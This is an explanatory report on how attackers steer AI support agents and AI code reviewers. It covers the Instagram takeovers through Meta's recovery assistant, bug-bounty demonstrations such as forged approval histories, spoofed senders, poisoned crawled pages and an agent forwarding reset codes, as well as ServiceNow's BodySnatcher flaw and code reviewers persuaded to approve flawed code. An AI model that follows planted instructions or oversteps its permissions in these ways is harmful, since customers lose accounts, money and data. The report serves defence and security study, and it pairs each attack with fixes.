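# Attacks on AI customer support agents and AI code reviewers through the systems they are connected to

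## What AI support agents and AI code reviewers can reach, and why text can steer them

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces the words most likely to come next. Companies now use these models as AI support agents, which answer customers and can look up records or take actions for them, and as AI code reviewers, which read proposed code changes and comment on, approve or reject them. To be of much use, a support agent needs access to the customer database and the account tools, and a code reviewer needs access to the source code and some way to post its findings.

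Both also have to read what strangers write. Anyone can message a support desk, and on most public software projects anyone with an account can propose a change. An attacker can therefore try to get what the company holds by writing to the model instead of breaking into the database or code host. In 2025 and 2026, attackers did this to some companies, and security researchers demonstrated it against others.

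### One support request, step by step

A customer of an online shop might write through a chat window, web form or email address to say that a parcel never arrived and ask for a refund. The shop's software files the message as a case in the customer relationship management (CRM) system, the shop's database of customers, sales leads and support cases.

The software then assembles the prompt, the text the model works from. It starts with the operator's instructions, in which the shop's staff set out the tone to take, the refund policy, and which matters to hand over to a person. A list of available tools follows, and then the customer's message. The software also searches for relevant material and pastes in what it finds, typically a few help articles and the customer's record with its earlier cases. The shop didn't write all of this text, since an old case contains whatever somebody typed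 into the form at the time.

The model can use the order system only through tool calls, which are requests for ordinary software to do something, such as fetch a record or send an email. Each call names a function and the values to use with it, such as an order number. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt, and the model runs again. Another call may issue the refund. Finally, the model writes a reply, and the software sends it to the customer.

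Which customer records a support agent can reach depends equally on whose permissions its tools use and where the customer number comes from. Support software often connects to the CRM through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and may be able to read every customer's record. If the software takes the customer number from the login session, the model can fetch only that customer's record, whatever the message says, but if the model takes the number from the conversation, a message can cause it to fetch another customer's record.

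### One pull request, step by step

A pull request is a proposed code change that a contributor submits for review before the project merges it. The code host GitHub uses this term, and its competitor GitLab calls it a merge request. Besides the code itself, the contributor writes a title, a description, a short message for each saved step and comments inside the code. An AI code reviewer normally reads all of these because they explain what the change is for.

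*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that projects run AI code reviewers. In the first, a project runs a general-purpose coding agent on a workflow runner, a temporary machine where a code host runs automated jobs, often with access to credentials. The open-source project strapi does this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When a contributor opens a pull request or marks it as ready, a runner starts, copies the repository and launches the agent with a prompt written by strapi's developers, essentially a checklist for code quality and security. The configuration also lists the tools the agent may use, including a command for posting comments. An agent of this kind can search the project's files, read the history of earlier changes and look things up on the web before it posts its review.

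Other projects install a reviewer that an outside company operates. CodeRabbit, a specialised service, had more than 200,000 installations by March 2026, according to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026). Its reviewer draws on the project's configuration, the output of more than 25 code-checking programs, open and past issues from GitHub and the task tracker Jira, stored lessons from earlier feedback, and web searches. GitHub's own reviewer, sold under the Copilot name, reads linked issues and other pull requests and keeps a memory from one review to the next, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026). Each of these additions improves the review, but several bring in text that outsiders may have written.

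An access token is a digital key that lets one service act in another without a password, and GitHub issues one to every workflow job. Depending on the project's settings, the job can use the token only to read the repository or also to change it. The job may also have access to other secrets, such as the key the project uses to pay for the model. In GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* (2026), Andrea Griffiths describes a dangerous kind of workflow, which copies text from a pull request, an issue or a commit message into a prompt and passes the model's answer to the command line, all with the token's permissions. A later section covers cases in which AI code reviewers leaked such credentials. When a project uses an outside service, the vendor holds the keys for all of its customers.

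*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that changes written by AI coding agents waited a median of 1.2 minutes for their first AI review when the author and reviewer were different products, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same. At that speed, the AI code reviewer has probably processed a stranger's text before any maintainer sees it. On a public project the review is public too, so the person who opened the pull request can read it. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers from The Pragmatic Engineer, relays anecdotes about developers who simply approve a change when the AI review raises nothing of substance.

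### How widely companies use them

The available surveys of customer service cover money and intentions more than actual use of AI. In October 2025, the technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) polled 321 service leaders, and 91 percent reported pressure from executives to implement AI. In its poll of 199 service leaders in April and May 2026, spending on AI had risen by 38 percent while overall service budgets had grown by 2 percent. Gartner reported in July 2026 that only 24 percent of service leaders could demonstrate positive financial returns across their uses of AI, and that customers' use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022. These figures do not show how many companies let a model open customer records or change accounts, which one would want to know to assess security.

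Outsiders can count AI code reviews on public projects because the reviews are publicly visible. According to a widely circulated figure, 1 in 7 pull requests involved AI review in late 2025. Alexopoulos and colleagues use this figure in their introduction and credit *State of AI Code Review* by PullFlow, a company that builds code review software. The underlying count comes from PullFlow employee Zak Mandhro, whose *GitHub Copilot just crushed every AI review startup (40.3M PR analysis)* puts the share of pull requests with an AI reviewer at 14.9 percent in November 2025, up from 1.1 percent in February 2024. He counted only active public repositories, those with at least ten pull requests a month and a minimum of review feedback. This excludes projects where nobody reviews anything, so the share across all public pull requests was probably lower.

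GitHub's own figure is higher, but it is a share of reviews rather than of pull requests. In March 2026 GitHub said that Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on its site, and that over 12,000 organizations ran it automatically on every pull request. Bruno Garcia, who works on a competing reviewer at the software company Sentry and keeps a public tracker of such bots, explains in the tracker's *Methodology* that counting reviews exaggerates the bots' reach, because a bot typically runs again each time the contributor adds something, whereas a person reviews once or twice.

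Researchers without a product to sell have mostly studied pull requests that AI agents wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that 8.8 percent of 2.83 million such pull requests received at least one review from an AI product they could identify. They treat their count as a lower bound, and it excludes code that people write. That count grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. In popular repositories, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI agents were the only recorded reviewers for 59 percent of the agent-written pull requests that got any review, although a maintainer can look at a change without leaving a comment. All the public counts exclude private repositories, where companies keep most of what an attacker would want to steal.

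### Why text can steer a model

Most software keeps instructions separate from data, or can be made to. Databases are the standard example. In a SQL injection attack, someone types database code into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the input can never become a command.

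Language models do not enforce a separation between instructions and other text. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model only predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The operator's instructions, the help article and the customer's complaint all reach the model as one stream of tokens. Developers can mark the boundaries between them and can train a model to give the operator's part more weight. These measures make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instruction, but do not rule it out.

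Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection. David C considers the analogy dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a cure as complete as the one for SQL injection, and he doubts that one will come. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the problem to everything going into a single sequence of tokens, and David C agrees. Willison adds that models do not behave the same way every time, so an instruction that fails once may succeed on another attempt.

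An attack is direct when the attacker writes to the model, as a customer does in a support chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads later, such as a form, an email or a code comment. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's software will feed the CV to a model. Indirect injection is harder to notice because the person using the model may be an honest employee with an ordinary question, and the attacker may have submitted the form weeks earlier.

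The text does not have to look like an instruction. In a demonstration on isolated copies of real projects, Alexopoulos and colleagues got AI code reviewers to accept code that reintroduced 32 of 33 known security flaws by adjusting the explanations that accompanied it. A reviewer has to consider such explanations to do its job, so it is difficult to say where legitimate persuasion ends.

Whether any of this does damage depends on the agent's tools. Security engineers have long called a program a confused deputy when it is led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. A customer cannot query the CRM, but can talk to a support agent that can. In an authorised test, Rodney Beede of the company Life360 examined two internal assistants that employees used through the workplace chat program Slack. Beede reports in *Confused Deputies in Slack* that the assistants acted with the broad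 permissions of their service accounts instead of those of the employee asking. In shared conversations, they disclosed email and meeting data that belonged to other employees. The flaw would be the same at a customer support desk.

Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for before each action. David C, however, calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that a company should assume a successful injection is as useful to the attacker as direct access to every tool the model can call.

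### Three questions for every case

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. It is a test for one kind of damage, data theft. The way out can be inconspicuous, such as a web request, an image that loads from an outside address, or a link for somebody to click. Willison cites an attack that researchers found against GitHub's official connector for AI agents. That connector alone let an agent read public issues, which anybody can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed private contents.

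A support agent comes close to the trifecta by its very purpose, since it reads customer records and replies to whoever wrote in. But an attacker can also do harm when no data leaves. A refund paid to the wrong person is one example, and an approved change with a hidden flaw is another. A slightly wider set of questions covers these cases as well:

1. Who can write text that the system reads?
2. What may the system do?
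3. Where can its output go?

The company often underestimates how many people can write text that ends up in the prompt. They include the person in the conversation and everyone who ever filled in a form, opened an issue or sent an email that the system reads. What the system can do depends on the permissions of its token or service account, not on the operator's instructions. It cannot reveal other customers' orders if its account cannot read them, whereas an instruction never to reveal them is only more text in the prompt. Data can leave through the reply or the posted review, and also through any tool that contacts an outside address. Willison notes that after researchers reported a flaw, vendors usually closed the route by which data got out, which stops that particular theft but leaves the model as easy to steer as before. Other remedies are in "What limits the damage".

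What attackers want from the two kinds of system differs, and so do the permissions that put it within reach.

| What the attacker seeks | Where it usually lies | What puts it within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | AI support agent | Tools that search the CRM or past cases |
| Control of accounts | AI support agent | Tools that change contact details or restore access |
| Money | AI support agent | Tools that issue refunds or credits |
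| Credentials | AI code reviewer | Secrets on the workflow runner, or keys that an outside vendor holds |
| Source code | AI code reviewer | Read access to private repositories |
| Merging of bad code | AI code reviewer | Approval rights, or a favourable review on which a person relies |

The attackers in the Instagram takeovers, described next, wanted control of accounts. Credentials are the most versatile item in the table, because an attacker who has copied a token no longer needs the model. The token usually works from any computer until it expires or somebody revokes it. If it grants write access to a repository, the attacker can also read and change the source code.

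## Meta's support assistant and the Instagram account takeovers

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support agent meant to help people who could not log in. Meta, which owns Instagram, later reported that up to 20,225 accounts were affected. The system let a stranger choose which email address would receive the means to reset someone else's password.

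### An assistant for people who cannot log in

Meta first described the assistant in December 2025, in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), which announced a test, on Facebook only, of a support agent that could help people recover an account or change its settings. Meta said in the same post that it had also changed account recovery in general, with systems that were better at recognising a person's usual device and familiar locations, and an option for users to take a selfie video as further proof of identity.

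The owner of a locked Instagram account could spend weeks going back and forth with an automated ticketing system, according to the blog Cybersecguru, as quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime.

The general rollout began on 19 March 2026. In its announcement, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and listed password resets among the actions it could take. Meta said the assistant would take such actions on Facebook and, "in the future", on Instagram, but much of the later news coverage took the announcement to mean that the assistant could reset Instagram passwords from the first day. The announcement separately covered help for people who could not log in, which Meta had begun to offer on both services in "select cases" in the United States and Canada, with more countries to follow.

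Account recovery is harder to secure than a refund because the people using it have no login session to identify them. The recovery tool has to accept a username from whoever is asking, so its security depends entirely on the proof of ownership it requires.

### What the system accepted as proof

The technology news site 404 Media first reported the takeovers on 1 June, in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (Koebler, 2026). The article describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sends an eight-digit code to the new address, the attacker types the code into the chat, and a password reset follows. The attacker had used a public mailbox, and TechCrunch verified that the code had arrived there in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026),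 published later the same day.

A code sent by email shows that the person who enters it can read that mailbox. This is reasonable evidence that the person owns the account if the owner registered the address years ago, but not if the person supplied it a minute ago. Websites can legitimately use a code to check that a new address was typed correctly when a logged-in user adds one, because the login has already established who the user is, which nothing had done in the takeovers.

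Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to state attorneys general, gives the company's explanation. Users of the recovery tool, which the letter calls High Touch Support, could ask for a password reset link by email. The software should have refused the request if the address they gave differed from the one on the account, but because of a bug it sent the link anyway. Unlike the video, the letter mentions neither a code nor a newly linked address. In Koebler's account a reset email arrives after the code, and Meta may be describing only that last stage. In both versions, the main flaw is that nothing compared the new address with the old one.

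Attackers also used a VPN, a service that routes traffic through a computer somewhere else, to appear to connect from the victim's region. In *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), MacRumors inferred that Meta treated location as a sign of ownership, citing the December post about familiar locations. Location is poor evidence of ownership because many people's home cities are easy to find out. Koebler saw text files circulating on the messaging service Telegram that listed desirable usernames next to their owners' cities.

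The disguised location may also have made the attacks harder for Meta to detect. In its March announcement, Meta cited a takeover that its AI systems stopped by detecting a login from a new location together with a password change and profile edits. An attacker who seems to be in the owner's city does not produce the first of those signs.

According to MacRumors, Meta asked for a selfie in some cases, and attackers used AI to get past that check too. Meta did not mention selfies in its letter. If the report is right, some of the takeovers involved a second weakness, in the selfie check. Comparing email addresses would have made that weakness harmless only as long as the tool required the registered address.

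### Who lost accounts, and how Meta responded

Most of the attackers whose motives are apparent wanted usernames to sell. Short names and common words, which Instagram's earliest users claimed, have long fetched high prices on an underground market. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* notes that thieves previously had to deceive the owner, bribe phone company staff or break into the owner's email. The people who released the video claimed, according to Krebs on Security, to have taken names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

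Other attackers wanted an audience and posted pro-Iranian images on the account of the Obama White House, which had been dormant since 2017, and on that of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. News reports also named the cosmetics retailer Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work for Meta, among the victims. Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports that Wong told Reuters it took five to ten minutes to get her account back. Other victims told Koebler that they could find no way to reach a human.

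The hack of the Obama White House account is the most famous case and the least certain. The Next Web reports that Meta confirmed the hack to TechCrunch but disputed that it was done with this method. Android Central's *Meta AI helped hackers steal Instagram accounts, and my trust is gone* cites BBC coverage in which Meta spokesman Andy Stone also rejected claims that the assistant had helped hijack world leaders' accounts. Meta has not said publicly how else the attackers got in.

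Attackers knew of the flaw well before Meta did. Koebler found that one Telegram channel had posted about it at the end of March, within two weeks of the rollout. According to Meta's records, the breach began on 17 April. The early attempts may have failed, Meta's logs or counting method may have missed them, or the channel may have exaggerated. On 31 May, instructions spread across several Telegram channels. Meta discovered the problem that same day, according to the letter, which contains no explanation of how. The timing suggests that Meta learned of it from the publicity or the accompanying burst of takeovers, after its own monitoring had missed the pattern for more than six weeks.

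According to the letter, Meta first disabled the support tool on 31 May, which took the faulty code out of service, and cancelled every outstanding reset link the tool had generated. It then put all potentially affected accounts behind a security check that owners had to pass to get back in, and told them to choose new passwords. On 1 June Stone announced that the issue "has been resolved", although Meta had not yet repaired the faulty code. The letter, written four days later, lists that repair as something Meta "will" do.

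### The count and the exposed data

The total of 20,225 people affected comes from an entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a public register in which companies report breaches that affect the state's residents. The entry lists 30 people affected in Maine and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The copy of the letter that Meta sent to Nebraska lists 37 people affected there.

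Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the support tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. The letter calls the Nebraska number an upper bound because some of these people may have used the tool to recover their own accounts. SecurityWeek rightly applies the same caution to the national filing, because the uncertainty comes from the counting method. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* instead treats the number as a minimum, reporting "at least" 20,225 people.

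The count is an upper limit only for the group Meta chose to include. It leaves out anyone whose password an attacker reset without managing to log in, and any takeover before 17 April. It also leaves out people who had exchanged private messages with the victims, although an intruder could have read their side of those conversations too.

It is unclear from Maine's entry whether the total covers the whole world or only the United States. Maine and Nebraska together have about one percent of the US population and 67 affected users. At the same rate, roughly 7,000 users would be affected nationwide, and the rest of the total would be abroad. This estimate is weak because it relies on two small states, and owners of coveted usernames may be concentrated in places such as California and New York.

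An attacker who took over an account could see whatever its owner could see. Meta lists contact details, date of birth, posts, direct messages, account activity and linked services, and says it does not know what, if anything, the attackers looked at. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June, adds that an intruder may also have entered Facebook or Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account. The attackers entered accounts one at a time as the user, so they did not need to break into a Meta database.

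### What two-factor authentication stopped

Two-factor authentication requires something besides the password at login, such as a code from an app or a text message to the owner's phone. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers could still request a password reset for accounts that used it, but could not take over those accounts with the new password because they lacked the owner's phone. The letter to the attorneys general contains the same account, and the attackers said their method failed against every account with two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security concludes that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have prevented the takeovers.

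Two-factor authentication still protected the accounts that used it because it was applied at login, which the recovery tool did not control. Support desks are commonly asked to turn it off for people who have lost their phones. If the assistant had been able to do that, the same missing comparison could have exposed those accounts too.

Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* contradicts this. It reports Wong's claim that somebody took over a second account of hers, which had a four-letter name, even though two-factor authentication was on. Hers was one of several claims that the attacks continued after the fix.

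### Claims that the method still worked

On 2 June, the day after Stone's announcement, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels told TechCrunch that the method still worked. Users of one channel claimed this was because Meta had removed only the button that opened the support chat, and that its servers still accepted the same requests from anyone who sent them with a script. Android Authority repeated this claim.

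The explanation is technically plausible, because removing a button does not by itself make the server reject the request that the button used to send. But nobody outside Telegram is on record as having reproduced the attack after 31 May, and people who sell stolen usernames, or the method for stealing them, benefit if others believe it still works. Usernames on sale after that date could have been stolen earlier. Stone also said that some people would receive password reset notifications or face security questions because Meta was securing their accounts, and a worried user could easily mistake these for an attack.

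That does not explain everything. Wong said she had lost an account, not just received a strange email, and Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, reported the loss of a five-letter username. Neither report shows which method the thief used. Against these reports, Meta told state officials in writing that it took the faulty code out of service on 31 May, and its notice to users gives the same day as the end of the breach. A false statement of this kind to an attorney general would carry legal risk, so the letter deserves more weight than an anonymous channel. Still, the letter is Meta's account of its own systems, and no independent investigator has published a check of it.

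### Whether this was prompt injection

Reuters, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, cited cybersecurity experts who called the attack prompt injection. Aiden Sinnott, a principal threat researcher at the security company Sophos, also called it a form of prompt injection, according to Arthur, a company that sells AI software. In its letter, Meta said instead that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a separate code path" that failed to verify the email address.

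The takeovers would count as prompt injection only if Meta had instructed the model to refuse such requests and the attackers had persuaded it to comply anyway, but Meta has not published the model's instructions. The request in the video contained no disguise and no attempt to override anything. A locked-out user with a new email address might have written the same thing, and the assistant treated it as routine. Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the case hardly qualified. He advised against giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in a single exchange.

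Others focused on the assistant's permissions. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had received "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* calls the assistant a confused deputy. The term fits because the attacker had no right to change the account, but the recovery system did, and it used that right without establishing whom it was acting for. A conventional web form with the same bug would have been just as dangerous.

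Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug, which is less awkward for a company that has promised investors a great deal from AI than a model that strangers can manipulate. The claim that the tool "worked properly" is also generous, because it treats the part that failed as separate from the tool. Users dealt with one recovery service, and that service gave their accounts away. Still, the available evidence supports Meta's narrower point that the attackers did not need to manipulate the model, as long as the software behind it accepted any address.

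The two diagnoses call for different repairs. If the problem had been prompt injection, Meta's engineers would have worked on the model. They could have written stricter instructions, trained it to recognise suspicious requests or filtered what users type, but none of these would have stopped every attempt. A missing check can be fixed with a few lines of conventional code. Before sending anything, the recovery software compares the address in the request with the one on the account and stops if they differ. The check works however persuasive the conversation was, and whether the request came from the chat window or a script. The section "What limits the damage" discusses checks of this kind further.

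Honest users who have lost access to their old mailbox will fail the comparison just as a thief does. Cybersecguru lists relinking a lost email address among the common tasks that the assistant was supposed to take over. Meta can turn these users away, or it can accept other evidence, such as a selfie video, and then a person or a program has to judge whether the evidence is genuine. If a language model makes that judgement, attackers might again be able to persuade it, and the experts who spoke of prompt injection would have a stronger case.

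Leaving the decision to a person does not rule out the mistake either. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers talk human support staff into the same mistake, and the cases in "Impersonated customers and forged approvals at support desks" confirm this. The Next Web, however, asserts that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity first. In Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, blames engineers who were "going overboard to use AI for everything" and had no incentive to work on security. No published evidence connects the bug to Meta's recent layoffs of thousands of employees.

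Meta said in its letter that it would bring the tool back only after correcting the check at the point where users enter Instagram's recovery process. It was also reviewing similar recovery processes on its other services. In its notice of 12 June, Meta told users that it had fixed the bug and turned off the tool, but gave no date for a relaunch. No lawsuit or official inquiry devoted to the takeovers appears to have become public since then.

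## Impersonated customers and forged approvals at support desks

Meta's recovery tool accepted an email address that the person asking had just supplied. Other companies' AI support agents have relied on evidence that is just as easy to produce. Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher and founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, showed this by testing them, and presented his results at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the work earned more than $50,000 within a few weekends in bug bounties, which are payments businesses make to outsiders who report security flaws.

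These were demonstrations, not criminal attacks. The bounties suggest that companies accepted many of the flaws as genuine. However, the article names hardly any of the companies, uses fictional ones in several examples, and doesn't give the number of agents that withstood the same tests, so it doesn't show how common the flaws are. It also describes few fixes, although the necessary fix is fairly clear for most of the flaws.

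### The sender's address

Anyone can put any sender address on an email. Mail servers can check which domain a message came from, but this helps only if the support software uses the result. One chatbot that De Ceukelaire tested let customers continue a chat by email and accepted the displayed sender address without checking it. By posing as a customer, he could make the chatbot send that customer a phishing email from the company's own support address.

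The same mistake is more serious when the agent has tools. Once the software has matched the email to a customer's account, the agent may disclose billing statements, edit the profile or transfer money. A reply sent only to the real customer would not expose their data, but some agents also replied to everyone copied on the incoming email, which could include the impostor.

Checking the sender did not always help, because an email can contain several sender addresses and different parts of the software may read different ones. In one variant, the mail system verified the attacker's own address, the agent looked up the victim's account, and the reply went back to the attacker. In another, which involved no impersonation, the mail system ignored part of an oddly written address, but the customer database read that part as another customer's address and returned that customer's profile.

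Developers can fix this by having the software decide once, before the model runs, which account a message belongs to. The software should reject messages whose sender is ambiguous and pass an internal account number, rather than the address as typed, to every later step. Replies should go only to the address on file.

Even an email that really comes from the customer's mailbox may not express the customer's wishes. An automatic out-of-office reply can repeat words from the message that triggered it, so an attacker's request may reach the support desk in a properly authenticated email from the customer. Support software can ignore automatic replies, but it is safer to require the customer to log in and confirm any payment or account change requested by email.

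Some agents asked for a one-time code, sent to the customer's address, before they changed anything. One agent limited wrong guesses but counted them separately for each way of writing the address, so writing it differently gave the attacker three more attempts. Automated telephone lines were often weaker. Some relied on the caller's number, which a caller can fake, and others on a few personal details. In one case, the researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number. Companies can close these gaps by counting failed attempts per account across chat, email and telephone, and by issuing a new code for each attempt.

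A support inbox also receives messages meant for the company itself, such as password reset codes for its social media accounts. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an agent that watches such an inbox, remembers earlier messages and can open web addresses. An attacker first emails the agent, posing as the social network, with an instruction for handling the next message from that sender. When the real code arrives, the agent passes it on to the attacker, who can then log in as the company. This is indirect prompt injection, and the agent has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. To defend against it, the company can receive reset codes at an address that no agent reads and stop the agent from contacting arbitrary websites.

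### A history that the customer can write

When people reply to an email, their mail program usually quotes the earlier messages below the reply. Some support software splits this quoted text into separate messages and displays each under the name of its supposed author. But the customer can type anything in the quoted text, including an exchange that never took place. In the researchers' example, a customer invents an earlier message in which the support team approves a $4,200 refund. The software displays it as a message from staff, and the agent pays the refund. The example uses an invented company, so it is unclear whether any business lost that sum.

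The model in this example need not have misread anything, because the conversation it received contained an approval from the support team. Telling it to be more suspicious would therefore be a poor remedy. The software should take the history from its own records of what staff sent and treat everything in an incoming email, including quotations, as the sender's words. An approval should be an entry in the refund system that only a logged-in employee can create, and the refund tool should check for that entry before paying.

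The history also includes the results of tool calls, which customers can sometimes influence. In one case, the software put whatever a customer entered as a special offer's number into a file path without checking it. The researchers used this to direct the software to a file they had uploaded as a profile picture, and the agent read the invented discount in that file as the company's offer. This is an old flaw in web programming, and developers normally prevent it by accepting only numbers that match an existing offer and by storing customers' uploads where the offer system cannot read them.

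Many support desks give each case its own email address containing a consecutive number. An outsider can guess these addresses and insert a message into other people's open cases, where the agent will read it as part of the conversation. If the agent can also contact outside websites, the message may cause it to send a summary of the case to one of them. Random case numbers make guessing impractical, and the software can refuse messages from anyone not already part of the case.

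### An approver who sees a different message

Companies often have an employee approve what the agent proposes. This works only if the employee and the agent see the same message, and email does not guarantee that. An email can contain two versions of its text, one with formatting and one without. A mail program shows the employee the formatted version, in which a customer asks for a password reset, while the agent may read the plain version, which contains different text. The sender can also make text invisible to the employee, or link to an image on a server that returns one picture to a person's mail program and another to the agent.

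An employee who clicks "approve" in such a case has not been careless. The support software should reduce each email to a single version, save its own copy of any image, and show the employee exactly what the model received. Showing the action itself, with the amount and the recipient, also helps, because a payment to a stranger is harder to disguise than the request. The section "What limits the damage" covers other limits of human confirmation.

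De Ceukelaire found a related weakness in the AI assistant built into Google's Chrome browser. Invisible text in an email could make the assistant add confidential details from the conversation to the reply's address when the user asked it to draft a reply. The user would still send the email, but would notice the added details only by inspecting the address closely. Chrome's vulnerability programme marked his report "Won't Fix".

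### Public pages indexed as company policy

Many companies use a crawler, a program that regularly copies pages from the company's website, to supply the articles that a support agent searches. The crawler may treat every page as if the company had written it, although customers write some of them. In one demonstration, researchers posted a forum comment about a discount code that did not exist. After the crawler next copied the site, the agent could quote the code to other customers, and employees saw a citation that looked the same as a citation to an internal document.

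A more persistent variant exploited user profiles. Crawlers fetch certain standard pages on every visit, and some websites let users register a name that turns their profile into one of those pages. The researchers filled the profile with instructions that took effect when a customer typed a particular phrase in the chat. The profile could also contain links to addresses inside the company's network, which the crawler would open.

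The company can give the crawler a list of the pages its staff maintain, instead of letting it copy the whole site. If forum posts are useful enough to keep, the software can label them as customers' opinions in the prompt and in the citation. The website should reserve the names of standard pages, and the crawler should not be able to reach internal addresses. None of these measures requires the model to recognise a lie, which is hard when the lie is an ordinary sentence about a discount.

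### ServiceNow and the borrowed administrator

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to run their help desks and store related records. In *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, published by the security company AppOmni in January 2026, AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello describes a flaw he found through which an outsider could act as any user of a ServiceNow customer's system and run AI agents with that user's permissions. AppOmni calls the flaw BodySnatcher.

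The flaw was in how ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, connected to other programs. Employees can write to Virtual Agent from a workplace chat such as Slack without logging in to ServiceNow. The software therefore used a secret key to identify the program contacting it and a procedure called account linking to identify the person writing. ServiceNow shipped new connections for AI agents with the same key for every customer, and account linking on those connections required only an email address. Anyone who had the key and knew an administrator's email address could therefore write to Virtual Agent as that administrator. Passwords and two-factor authentication did not prevent this because the attacker never had to log in.

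Costello considered the impersonation a minor risk by itself. An impostor could send requests to the human help desk in an administrator's name but could not read the answers, which went to an address fixed in advance. Costello found that AI agents made the risk serious, because a message to Virtual Agent could start any active AI agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the customer had never made that agent available in a chat. ServiceNow had supplied every customer of its AI product with a sample agent that could create records in any table of the database. In his demonstration, Costello used this agent to create a user account and give it administrator rights. He then set a password through the normal "forgot password" page and logged in.

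ServiceNow had configured the sample agent to ask for confirmation before it created a record. But the agent asked the person in the conversation, who was the impostor. Costello could not see the question, but he knew it would come and sent his consent. The confirmation would have been an obstacle if the software had required it to come from a logged-in session.

The agent followed an undisguised instruction from someone the software had identified as an administrator, so, as at Meta, nobody had to trick the model. This again makes the agent a confused deputy. AppOmni concludes that AI agents amplify the impact of traditional security flaws. It also calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but that claim deserves some caution because AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's agents.

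Both companies say that AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025 and that ServiceNow repaired it on 30 October. ServiceNow's entry in the public register of software flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), was published on 12 January 2026 and rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to the entry, in October ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts and supplied updates to customers who run the software themselves or have unusual configurations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) urged users to install the updates.

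No real attack is known. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. An assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the register on 14 January also lists exploitation as "none".

ServiceNow replaced the shared key and removed the sample agent. AppOmni says these changes fix only one instance of the problem, since customers may have built equally powerful agents or connected other programs with equally weak account linking. It recommends requiring a second factor whenever the software links an outside identity to an account. Administrators have to make sure the linking procedure performs this check, because changing the setting is not enough. AppOmni also advises them to review new agents before use and switch off idle ones, because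 attackers can exploit an active agent even if nobody uses it.

AppOmni had earlier demonstrated an attack on ServiceNow's agents that did use prompt injection. CyberScoop reports that a user with few permissions could hide instructions in a record that a more privileged colleague's agent would later process. That agent could then enlist more powerful agents, because the default settings grouped them into teams and let them find one another. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection turned on. ServiceNow said the feature was working as designed and clarified its documentation. Customers themselves therefore have to separate the agents or require human supervision for the powerful ones.

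### Discounts and free use of the model

In the best-known attempt to win money from a sales chatbot, in late 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, told its ChatGPT-based bot to agree with everything he said. According to the business magazine Fast Company, the bot eventually agreed to sell him a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. This was direct prompt injection, done more for amusement than profit, and there is no sign that he got the car. Although a bot that only writes text can embarrass a dealership, the ordering software would need to check prices if the bot could issue binding orders.

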